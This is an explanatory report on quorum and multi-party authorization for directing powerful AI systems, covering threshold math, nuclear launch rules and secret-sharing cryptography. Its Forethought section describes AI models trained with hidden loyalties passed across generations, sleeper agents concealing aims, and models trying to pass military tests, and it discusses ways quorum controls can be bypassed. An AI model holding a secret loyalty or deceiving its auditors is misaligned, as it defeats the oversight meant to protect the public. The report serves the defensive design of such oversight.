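# Quorum and Multi-Party Authorization for Directing the Most Powerful AI Systems

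## What is being authorized, and the case for more than one keyholder

Multi-party authorization means that an order takes effect only when several separate people or bodies approve it. Companies use it for large cheques, banks for vaults, and armed forces for nuclear weapons. Several authors now propose it for the most powerful AI systems, because anyone who can single-handedly direct such a system holds great power. Directing an AI system means deciding what values its training gives it, who may run it, what it must do, which safeguards apply, and when it stops.

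In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Shamir (1979) considers a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Giving every executive a copy of the key makes both signing and fraud easy. Fraud is hard if all the executives must take part, but one absent or obstinate colleague can then hold up every payment. The usual compromise is to require any three, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices and the company can pay its bills as long as three executives are available.

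In a k-of-n quorum (sometimes written "N-of-M"), an order is valid once any k of n keyholders approve it. A keyholder is a person, institution, state or AI system whose approval counts, and k is the threshold. Capture occurs when one party obtains enough approvals for an order it should not be able to give alone, for example by bribing keyholders, hacking them or appointing its friends. Paralysis occurs when too few keyholders are able and willing to approve an order that should go out. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, capture requires three approvals, while three absent or unwilling keyholders are enough for paralysis because only two remain. Those three form a blocking group, which in general has n − k + 1 members. Collusion is coordination among keyholders who use their combined approvals or refusals for their own ends.

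Raising the threshold to four of five makes capture harder and lets any two keyholders block an authorization. At five of five, every keyholder has a veto, which Shamir warned can paralyse a group.

The make-up of the quorum matters as much as its size. Shamir also described a weighted version, in which the company's president holds three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and each executive one. The threshold is still three pieces, so the president can sign alone. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990), written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a treaty that stops either country from acting alone by requiring two approvals from a Russian team and two from an American one. If each team had four members, a plain 4-of-8 rule would let either country act by itself. Simmons's rule makes obstruction easier, though, because three members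 of one team can block an action, while blocking under the plain rule would take five people.

### The acts that need approval

Unlike signing a cheque, directing an AI system involves at least seven separate acts, and different people may control each. Two of these acts concern the model specification and the model weights. The specification is the written statement of goals and rules that developers train a model to follow. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

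| Act | What it settles | What one person could do if this act alone lacked a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model specification | The model's goals and rules, including whose orders come first | Rank one official's orders above the law |
| Starting a large training run | What the next model can do and what it learns from | Train a successor with a hidden loyalty |
| Copying or decrypting the weights | Who can run the model, and where | Run a private copy out of everyone else's sight |
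| Removing safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and whether anyone monitors its use | Obtain help that the ordinary version would refuse |
| Giving consequential orders | What the running model does, for instance in a cyber operation | Turn a properly approved model to an illegitimate end |
| Deploying | Which institutions rely on the model, and with what powers | Install an unvetted model in an army or a ministry |
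| Stopping | When the model ceases to run | Shut off a system on which others depend |

Requiring a quorum for only one of these acts leaves the others unprotected. If five trustees must agree on any change to the model specification, but a single engineer can copy the weights, that engineer can retrain the copy on other examples. The approved specification would then no longer describe how the copy behaves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that any such retraining could produce a model that acts against its specification, and that technical staff routinely do this kind of retraining in their research.

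Stopping differs from the other six because a high approval threshold, which guards against abuse when starting a training run, prolongs the danger when a dangerous system needs to be halted. It may be sensible to require four approvals to start and only one to stop, though this would let any one keyholder interrupt the work.

### The argument from AI-enabled coups

The fullest case against leaving these acts to one person comes from the same work by Forethought, a research organisation. It begins with the fact that, before AI, nobody ever seized or ruled a country alone. Anyone who tried needed soldiers to use force, civil servants to administer and workers to run the economy, and any of them could refuse, leak or strike. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But even a few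 battalions are many people to persuade, and mature democracies have seldom faced coup attempts, because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to do the same.

If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader no longer has to win those people over. Forethought identifies three risk factors that follow.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to whoever heads the institution. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. In a crisis, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do when his orders conflict with the law.

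Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. By the time an army bought and tested a later model, the tampering would have happened several generations earlier, and the model could try hard to pass the tests.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. They might then be able to break into military systems or build their own force, even if no AI in the army were disloyal. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because the person with the best AI is best placed to hide an AI's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

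The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it, and both kinds of loyalty matter most where governments and armies have handed real work to AI. The evidence for its steps is uneven. The history of coups supports the claim that plotters have needed people. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until a chance comes to act on them, but Forethought called the deception of that time basic and easy to discover. The claim that a hidden loyalty could survive serious military testing is a forecast. But the case for a quorum does not need all three factors. Open obedience to one leader would be enough, and a leader could get it without any technical trick by pushing for it, if colleagues gave way.

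Forethought recommends much more than quorums. It says developers should write model specifications that require models to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties or evade security. Independent groups should test whether models can be made to break those rules, and auditors with access to the models' internals and training data should look for hidden loyalties. Security should hold even against a company's own senior executives. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share strong capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should require these measures through procurement and law, and build the expertise to oversee the companies. They should also buy military AI from more than one provider and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

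Forethought suggests several points at which a quorum could be required, but gives no numbers for any of them. Large groups of autonomous weapons could be required to act only on orders that several people approve, with more approvals for a larger change of objective and possibly a court's veto. Access to a model without guardrails could require permission from several parties. Models could refuse to do research that might serve a plot until several individuals sign off, and projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures than small ones.

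For weapons, it also offers the alternative of dividing the force among many officers, each in sole command of a small part. A rogue officer could then misuse only his own share. Joint approval prevents any officer from acting alone, but it gives anyone who captures the quorum control of the whole force.

Forethought concedes that a leader bent on seizing power could try to abolish such safeguards first. But it argues that others would notice and resist, that no government can rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that many people who would take power if it came easily would not fight through obstacles to get it.

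### Two people to launch, one to decide

Nuclear weapons are a long-standing example of multi-party control, though the control covers less than most people assume. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the two-person rule exists to minimise and detect any chance for a lone individual to do something wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. Both members must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certificates may not form a team.

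The rule also applies to launching land-based missiles. In the Delta One control centre, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, written for the Air Force, that two officers turning their keys together counts as one vote, and a launch requires votes from two separate crews.

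A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers each, and any two crews can launch the missiles. This 2-of-5 quorum makes a launch easier to carry out than to block. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, observes that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still go. That is true if the six make up three crews. Blocking a launch takes four crews, but a crew votes only when both its officers turn their keys, so four officers could block it if each came from a different crew. Even then, an Air Force aircraft can launch the missiles by radio. The low threshold is a deliberate compromise, under which one crew can neither start a launch nor prevent one. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, describe the two aims it balances as the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons should always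 fire on a legitimate order and never without one.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to launch, which is legal and political, from the ability to launch, which is physical. The two-person rule makes an unauthorized launch less likely by dividing the ability among many people, but it leaves the authority with the president alone.

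The people who carry out the order can serve as a check on it, but only to a degree. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and two former officials whom Knight-Boyle interviewed expect that staff at the command centre would question a president who called unexpectedly. But the crews in their bunkers receive a short coded message without reasons, so they have no basis for judging the order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

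Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal keyholder. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to get approval from him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a nuclear launch, and around January 2021 General Mark Milley asked officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. The officers had no duty to comply with either request.

A quorum on the decision would require more than the president's approval. Gronlund and Wright, in *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more*, propose that the Pentagon obtain the consent of additional designated officials before it carries out even a legal launch order. Lewis and Tertrais would go less far. They would have the president consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time permits, but none of them would have a veto, so the president could still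 authorize a launch alone.

The same two levels exist in AI. Two-party authorization at an AI company, where two employees must approve any copying of the weights, is a quorum on execution. This stops one employee from stealing the weights, but it does little to stop a chief executive who orders the copy if both employees treat his order as sufficient authority. A quorum on the decision needs keyholders who know what the order is for and can refuse it without losing their posts. AI also weakens the quorum on execution. A nuclear launch still passes through people who might refuse, but once AI systems carry out the orders, the only people left to object may be those who must approve the decision.

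### One controller or many

A single controller may be corrupt, under someone else's power, ill, mistaken or out of reach. Knight-Boyle recounts that after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held the card with his nuclear codes, and the FBI later recovered the card from the rubbish. A quorum can reduce both the risk that the wrong person takes control and the risk that no one can exercise it. A 3-of-5 rule still works if any two keyholders are lost or any two are corrupt, but not if both happen at once.

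The opposite worry is that several controllers will act slowly, disagree or collude. Former CIA director Michael Hayden, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described the US nuclear launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", with no provision for debate. A president facing an incoming attack might have less than ten minutes to decide. That short window is a good argument for sole authority, although Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see states that decide collectively as less credible.

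Collusion is harder to dismiss. Forethought warns that a committee set up to interpret a model's rules in doubtful cases could stage its own coup if AI systems deferred to it completely. Courts have a similar task today, but soldiers would probably ignore judges who claimed the powers of parliament and the army, whereas an AI system trained to defer to the committee would obey it. For a related reason, Forethought advises against merging all frontier development into one project unless other risks require it. A merger could ease the race between companies and improve security, but no rival developers would remain to examine the project's models, however many officials shared control inside it.

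How much delay matters depends on the act. In the American debate over nuclear launches, both sides accept that a president under nuclear attack has no time to seek anyone's consent. They disagree about first use, where there may be hours or days. Similarly, a new model specification or a months-long training run can wait a week for five signatures, but an order to halt an AI system that is already doing harm cannot wait that long.

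## How the threshold sets the odds of capture and paralysis

How often a quorum fails depends on k, n and how reliable the keyholders are. Let c be the chance that a given keyholder is compromised and will approve an order they should refuse. Let u be the chance that a given keyholder is unavailable, meaning absent or unwilling when a good order needs approval. In the simplest model, every keyholder has the same c and u, and keyholders fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.

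### The two formulas

Capture requires at least k compromised keyholders. The chance that i particular keyholders are compromised and the other n − i are not is cⁱ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) ways to pick i keyholders out of n, so the chance of exactly i compromised keyholders is C(n, i) times that product. Adding up every case from k to n gives the chance of capture:

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k, …, n

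Paralysis requires a blocking group of unavailable keyholders, which has at least n − k + 1 members. The same reasoning gives:

P(paralysis) = Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = n − k + 1, …, n

Capturing a 3-of-5 quorum requires at least three compromised keyholders. Five people can form ten trios, so when c is 5%, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The cases with four or five add 0.003%, which brings the chance of capture to about 0.12%. The table gives the results for six rules when c is 5% and u is 10%.

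| Rule | Capture | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With a fixed number of keyholders, a higher threshold makes capture less likely and paralysis more likely. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 cuts the chance of capture from 0.12% to 0.003% but raises the chance of paralysis from 0.86% to 8.1%. At 5-of-5, capture is almost impossible, but two in five good orders fail because a keyholder is missing or unwilling.

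Adding keyholders can reduce the risks of both capture and paralysis. A 2-of-3 quorum is safer than a single controller on both counts, 3-of-5 is safer than 2-of-3, and 4-of-7 is safer still. In a large group, the share of compromised keyholders settles near c and the share of available ones near 1 − u. If k/n lies between those two values, here 5% and 90%, both kinds of failure become rarer as the group grows. Unanimity lies outside that range, which is why ten keyholders who must all agree are paralysed 65% of the time. These results assume that keyholders are compromised or become unavailable independently of one another. A single event that affects several at once can undo most of the benefit of adding keyholders.

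The threshold has to rise as the group grows. If a 3-of-5 board gains two members and keeps its threshold of three, paralysis falls to 0.018%, but the chance of capture triples to 0.38% because an attacker needs any three of seven people instead of any three of five. Someone who wants to weaken a quorum could therefore propose adding members and present the change as a way to involve more people.

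The 5% and 10% are only illustrations, and mistakes about c matter a great deal because the chance of capture varies roughly with c to the power k. Doubling c from 5% to 10% makes capture of a 3-of-5 quorum about seven times as likely. The risk can also grow over time, because a secretly compromised keyholder may stay in place for years, whereas an absent one usually comes back. If each keyholder has a 5% chance per year of falling under someone's control and nobody ever finds out, 40% of them will be compromised after ten years, and the chance of capture will have risen to 32%. A quorum that looked very safe at first can therefore become much less safe without any change in the rule, unless someone regularly replaces or re-examines its members.

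### Choosing k by expected loss

Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad capture is compared with paralysis. If capture is R times as bad, the expected loss, in units of one paralysis, is R × P(capture) + P(paralysis). The best threshold k minimizes this sum.

With five keyholders, raising the threshold from three approvals to four prevents capture when exactly three keyholders are compromised, which has a probability of 0.113%. It also causes paralysis when exactly two keyholders are unavailable, which has a probability of 7.29%. If R is the harm of capture relative to paralysis, the fourth approval is worth requiring when R × 0.113% is greater than 7.29%, so R must be at least 65.

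The same comparison works for any step from k to k + 1. The number of possible groups is the same on both sides and cancels out, leaving a break-even value of

R = ((1 − u)/c)ᵏ × (u/(1 − c))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For five keyholders with the values used here, three approvals are best when R is between 0.38 and 65, four are best from 65 to about 11,000, and all five are best only above that. Each further approval multiplies the break-even value by 171, so a rough estimate of R is often enough. People who disagree about whether capture is two or fifty times as bad as paralysis should still agree on 3-of-5. If blocking a good order is much worse than approving a bad one, as it may be for an order to stop, R could fall below 0.38 and favour two approvals or one.

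*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), an economics paper, derives the same rule for a committee that must accept or reject investment projects. The members are honest but fallible. Each approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the lower probability p₂, and the committee accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. Setting p₁ to 1 − u and p₂ to c turns the paper's formula for the best k into the one above, so the arithmetic is the same whether a keyholder approves a bad order because of a bribe or a mistake.

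In their version, R depends on how much damage a bad project does compared with the value of a good one, and on how common bad projects are. If 99 of every 100 orders put to five keyholders are legitimate, R reaches 65 only when a wrongly approved order does about 6,400 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. That ratio is plausible where the harm is permanent, as when someone copies the weights of a very powerful model. For a routine software update, the ratio would be far lower, and a threshold of four would mostly cause delays.

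### Why any two quorums should overlap

A low threshold can also produce conflicting orders. Under a 3-of-6 rule, three keyholders could approve one model specification while the other three approve a different one. Both orders would be valid, and the engineers would have no way to tell which to follow.

Any two groups of k keyholders drawn from n share at least 2k − n members, so they are certain to overlap only if k is more than half of n. If every keyholder refuses to sign conflicting orders, one shared member is enough to stop two groups from authorizing them. The 2-of-5 rule for missile crews requires less than a majority, so two separate pairs of crews can both vote to launch, but they would be giving the same order.

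A quorum can approve contradictory orders if the two approving groups share only one member and that member is corrupt. In a 3-of-5 quorum, keyholders A, B and C could approve one order while C, D and E approve its opposite. This could happen even if only C is dishonest, as long as each of the other four has seen only one of the orders. The capture formula does not include this risk because C can do this without capturing the quorum.

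Computer scientists have studied this problem for data stored on many servers, some of which may lie, stay silent or give different answers to different people. They call such failures Byzantine. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how much quorums must overlap when up to f of the n servers may fail in this way. If clients sign the data digitally, a corrupt server cannot forge anything, but it can hide a new entry and hand out an old one. Malkhi and Reiter's example is a server that suppresses the news that someone has revoked a stolen key. Any two quorums must then share at least f + 1 servers to guarantee that one of the shared servers is honest, so the quorum size k must be at least (n + f + 1)/2.

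The same condition prevents contradictory orders, because an honest keyholder who belongs to both quorums will refuse to sign the second order. The threshold k can also be at most n − f, because the f corrupt members may refuse to take part and the others must be able to form a quorum without them. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f. To tolerate one double-signer, a group needs at least four keyholders and a threshold of three.

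To tolerate one double-signer, a group of five must require four approvals instead of three, which raises the paralysis rate to 8.1% in the example above. Adding two members is again the better option, because a 5-of-7 rule gives the same protection with a paralysis rate of 2.6% and is harder to capture than 4-of-5.

The overlap must be larger still if orders carry no signatures. If the operator of a data centre telephones the keyholders to ask which order is in force, a corrupt keyholder can invent an order as well as conceal one. Malkhi and Reiter show that quorums must then share at least 2f + 1 members. At least f + 1 of these are honest and up to date, and the operator can safely believe any answer that f + 1 people give, because there are at most f liars. The threshold rises to (n + 2f + 1)/2, and n must be greater than 4f, so tolerating one liar takes five keyholders instead of the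 four needed with signed orders.

The operator must be told f to apply this test. Disclosing f may be unwise, because an attacker could also learn from it how many keyholders to corrupt. Malkhi and Reiter offer a variant in which the person asking does not need to know f and takes the most common answer, using the latest date to break ties. This variant requires a larger group, with n at least 5f.

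### How many people should have to agree

Choosing k in the binomial model means deciding how many members of a group must agree before it acts, a question economists and philosophers have long studied. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider a citizen who is choosing the rules by which the group will later make decisions and who faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to him. They are highest when any single person can act for the group, fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

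Buchanan and Tullock illustrate what happens when any one person can act for everybody with a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street at public expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit of his own repairs and pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. Their "external costs" correspond roughly to what this report calls capture, and their "decision costs" to paralysis.

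Their account of decision costs implies that the chance u that a keyholder will refuse goes up with the threshold, an effect the binomial formula misses. When the threshold is well below n, a member who demands an exorbitant favour in return for his vote achieves little, because the others can turn to someone else. In a 3-of-5 quorum, for example, the other four keyholders can ignore him. Holding out is more rewarding near unanimity, and in a 5-of-5 quorum the others have to bargain with him because they need every vote. The 41% chance of paralysis that the formula gives for 5-of-5 is therefore probably too low for keyholders with interests of their own.

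Buchanan and Tullock see a simple majority as one possible rule among many, which would be the best one only by coincidence. They think a reasonable person would want several rules, with stricter ones for decisions that could do more damage. In their example, a town may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a piece of land. Forethought's idea of asking for more signatures on larger computing projects follows the same logic. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock add that only decision costs can justify anything short of unanimity.

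That conclusion is much weaker for keyholders than for citizens. In Buchanan and Tullock's argument, unanimity protects a citizen because he has a vote. If five keyholders control a powerful AI system, nearly all the people affected by their orders have no vote, and the five could unanimously approve something that harms everyone else. Requiring more approvals then protects outsiders only if some keyholders share their interests or answer to them, so who the keyholders are matters more than whether four or five must approve.

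Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose the rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. They concede that their analysis applies little to a society with a dominant group that expects to remain in power. The same may well be true of companies and states negotiating over AI. A state that expects to have the strongest systems has reason to want a low threshold that its friends can meet, and a weaker state has reason to demand a veto.

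### What happens when honest members make mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz study a committee whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they notice. In their model, a simple majority is the best threshold if members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and a project picked at random has an expected value of zero. If the proposals get worse, the committee should require more approvals. If the committee grows, the threshold should rise, but by less than the number of new members. When the two errors are equally likely, it should rise by about one for every two people who join.

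Better judgement among keyholders can justify a lower threshold. Suppose that approving bad orders does 20 times as much harm overall as blocking good ones. If each of five keyholders judges wrongly 20% of the time, in either direction, the best threshold is four. If they judge wrongly only 4% of the time, the best threshold is three, because three keyholders are already unlikely to be wrong together and requiring a fourth approval would mainly block good orders. Spending on better information for keyholders can therefore reduce both errors and the number of signatures needed.

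Sah and Stiglitz also compare a committee, in which everyone judges each proposal, with a hierarchy, in which a proposal goes to each level only after the level below has approved it. A hierarchy accepts exactly what a unanimous committee of the same size would accept. A hierarchy saves work, because the upper levels never see what the lower ones have rejected, but it can take longer. So an organisation that needs quick answers should ask all its keyholders at the same time rather than one after another.

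Sah and Stiglitz also observe that dividing a committee into two subcommittees, each with its own threshold, can do at least as well as any simple rule if the designer knows the conditions it will face. Simmons's treaty rule, which requires two Russian and two American approvals, has this form. But a rule made to fit one set of conditions may do worse than a simple one when those conditions change. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this may be why so many organisations keep to simple rules.

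In theory, a committee could avoid nearly all errors by growing without limit, provided that k/n stays between p₂ and p₁. The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If voters are right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

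Condorcet's theorem is a poor guide to how many keyholders an AI system should have. Sah and Stiglitz point out that each additional evaluation takes resources, so eliminating every error is not worthwhile. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters are not independent, and conclude more modestly that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, if all the keyholders read the best available report on a new model, each is better informed, but a mistake in the report will mislead them all. The theorem also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, whereas an AI quorum exists largely because one may be far worse than the other.

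### When unanimity lets more bad orders through

All the models so far assume that keyholders vote on their own beliefs, so a higher threshold always means fewer wrong approvals. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that if jurors in criminal trials vote strategically instead, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a less demanding rule, and that the danger may grow with the size of the jury.

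When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote decides the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore reason that if their vote matters, everyone else has voted to convict, and a group that large is probably right. The juror then votes to convict despite the doubt. But the others may have reasoned the same way, in which case their votes contain much less information than they seem to.

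The effect can be large in a group of five. Suppose that half of all proposed orders are bad, that the two errors are equally costly, and that each keyholder gets a private indication that is correct 80% of the time. Let s be the chance that a keyholder whose indication is unfavourable approves anyway. A good order then gets each approval with probability 0.8 + 0.2s, and a bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. The doubter's own evidence is four to one against the order, so he is undecided when the approvals of the other four are four to one in its favour:

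((0.8 + 0.2s)/(0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 4

This gives s = 0.56, a Nash equilibrium, which means nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The doubters approve more than half the time, with the following results.

| Rule and behaviour | Bad orders approved | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, each follows their own evidence | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5-of-5, each follows their own evidence | 0.03% | 67% |
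| 5-of-5, strategic voting | 11% | 37% |

In this example, strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a majority in both respects. The majority rule avoids this problem because a vote is decisive only when the other four split evenly, and each keyholder then does best to follow their own evidence. Under unanimity, wrong approvals rise from 8% with three keyholders to 14% with twelve.

The result depends on how cautious the keyholders are. If they approve an order only when at least 90% sure it is good, the rate of wrong approvals in the same model is 0.46% under 5-of-5 and 0.67% under 4-of-5. Unanimity is slightly safer, but it blocks 59% of good orders, compared with 26% under 4-of-5. When a mistake could be catastrophic, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument is therefore mainly a warning that requiring the last signature may add very little safety while blocking many more good orders.

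Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials. First, a single vote to acquit does not normally free the defendant, because a jury that cannot agree ends in a mistrial, which may lead to a new trial. Second, jurors talk to each other before they vote. Coughlan added each feature separately and found that, under fairly general conditions, jurors have no reason to vote against their own impression. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

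Both features may apply to keyholders, who can usually discuss an order and often send it back for changes. But people do not always use the chance to talk. Feddersen said in an interview that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

Experiments support part of each side's case. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, formed juries of three or six people, varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and let some juries deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The later *Experimental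 Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, describes growing evidence that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory implies.

All this work assumes that the members of the group want the same outcome. Requiring a fifth approval still helps against a keyholder who has taken a bribe, provided that the fifth person actually examines the order. If that person signs because four colleagues already have, an attacker who controls those four effectively controls the fifth too. Keyholders could guard against this by meeting to share their evidence and write down their doubts before anyone votes. But these meetings would also let dishonest keyholders find out who else might collude, so a rule that reduces honest mistakes may make collusion easier.

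## How a quorum rule is made binding

A quorum rule works only if an order with too few approvals has no effect, so something has to stop the people who run an AI system from carrying out such an order. The table lists four ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What goes in | What comes out | Who can still bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | A request and k recorded approvals | Permission for staff to act | Any administrator with the technical power to act, and any boss that administrator obeys |
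| Software access control | A request and k approvals from separate accounts | Temporary access, or an error message | Whoever administers the accounts, the software or the machine it runs on |
| Cryptography | k pieces of a key, or k contributions to a signature | A decrypted file or a valid signature | Anyone who obtains k pieces, or who controls a computer that rebuilds the key or checks the signature |
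| Hardware that checks signatures | An order and k signatures | A chip that acts on the order or ignores it | The chip's makers, and anyone able to open it without destroying its secrets |

A written procedure might require three of five officers to approve any copying of the model weights. If an administrator's account can copy the files without those approvals, the rule holds only as long as the administrator obeys it. The rule still gives a reluctant employee grounds to refuse and makes a violation easier to prove afterwards, but proof that comes a month later will do little to deter someone who expects to be in power by then.

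Access-control software counts the approvals itself. For example, an engineer asks to read the weights, three officers approve through their own accounts, and the software grants access for an hour. The engineer can no longer skip the approvals, but the people who administer the software can. They could add accounts to the list of approvers, lower the threshold, or read the files straight from the disk. A company can require the same quorum for any change to the list or the threshold. Direct access to the disk is harder to prevent, because someone has to maintain the machines, and a person with full control of a machine can replace the software on it. Encryption helps because an administrator who copies an encrypted file cannot read it without the key.

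### Splitting a key

The key then needs protection too. Shamir starts from an old puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. That lock must be different for each group, because any two groups together contain at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. The cabinet therefore needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

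Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that any two of three keyholders should be able to recover the secret number 9. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 19 becomes 2. A dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, say 5, and draws the line

y = 9 + 5x

The first keyholder receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 14. The second receives the value at x = 2, which is 19, or 2 modulo 17. The third receives the value at x = 3, which is 24, or 7 modulo 17. The secret is the value at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

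The first two keyholders can recover it by comparing their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 14 to 2, a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 14 − 5 = 9.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first keyholder knows only that the line has the value 14 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would give a slope of 14, a secret of 1 would give a slope of 13, and each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Real schemes use a prime far larger than 17. For a threshold of three, the dealer draws a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

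Shamir also pointed out that the dealer can replace the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 9 + 2x, gives the shares 11, 13 and 15. A thief who had stolen the first keyholder's old share and the second's new one would calculate 15 instead of 9. Replacing the shares every few months makes it harder for an attacker to collect them one at a time over years, if keyholders destroy the old ones. It doesn't help against a corrupt keyholder, who receives a new share each time.

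A key split into shares is vulnerable when the keyholders combine them. Shamir's cheque-signing device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. Anyone who has tampered with the device can keep a copy of the key and sign cheques alone from then on.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove that moment. A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, each keyholder does part of the computation with their own share of the secret key, and the results combine into an ordinary signature.

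*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme. A coordinator, who holds no secret, passes messages between the signers. In the first round, each signer draws secret random numbers and publishes a commitment, a value that fixes those numbers without revealing them. In the second round, the coordinator sends the signers the order and all the commitments. Each signer uses these to compute a number called the challenge, combines it with their share and their random numbers, and sends the result to the coordinator, who adds up the results.

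A simplified version uses the shares from the example above. The first two keyholders could recover the secret by counting the first share twice and the second minus once, which gives 2 × 14 − 2 = 26, or 9 modulo 17. Suppose the order produces a challenge of 3, and the two signers have drawn the random numbers 4 and 11.

- The first signer computes 4 + 3 × 2 × 14 = 88, which is 3 modulo 17.
- The second signer computes 11 − 3 × 2 = 5.
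- The coordinator adds them to get 8.

Someone who held the whole key, 9, and used the random number 15 (the sum of 4 and 11) would have computed 15 + 3 × 9 = 42, which also reduces to 8. The two keyholders have produced the same signature without either learning the key or the other's share. Their random numbers hide the shares, so a signer who uses the same random number for two orders can reveal their share. Because the challenge depends on the exact text of the order, nobody can reuse the signature for a different order.

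FROST remains secure against forgery even if the coordinator and up to k − 1 keyholders are corrupt. However, any chosen signer can make a signing attempt fail by refusing to sign or sending an invalid response. The coordinator then has to identify that signer and start again without them, so a single saboteur in a 3-of-5 group can delay signing but not prevent it. If a dealer creates the key shares, the dealer sees the whole key and could keep it, but the keyholders can avoid this by generating the key jointly.

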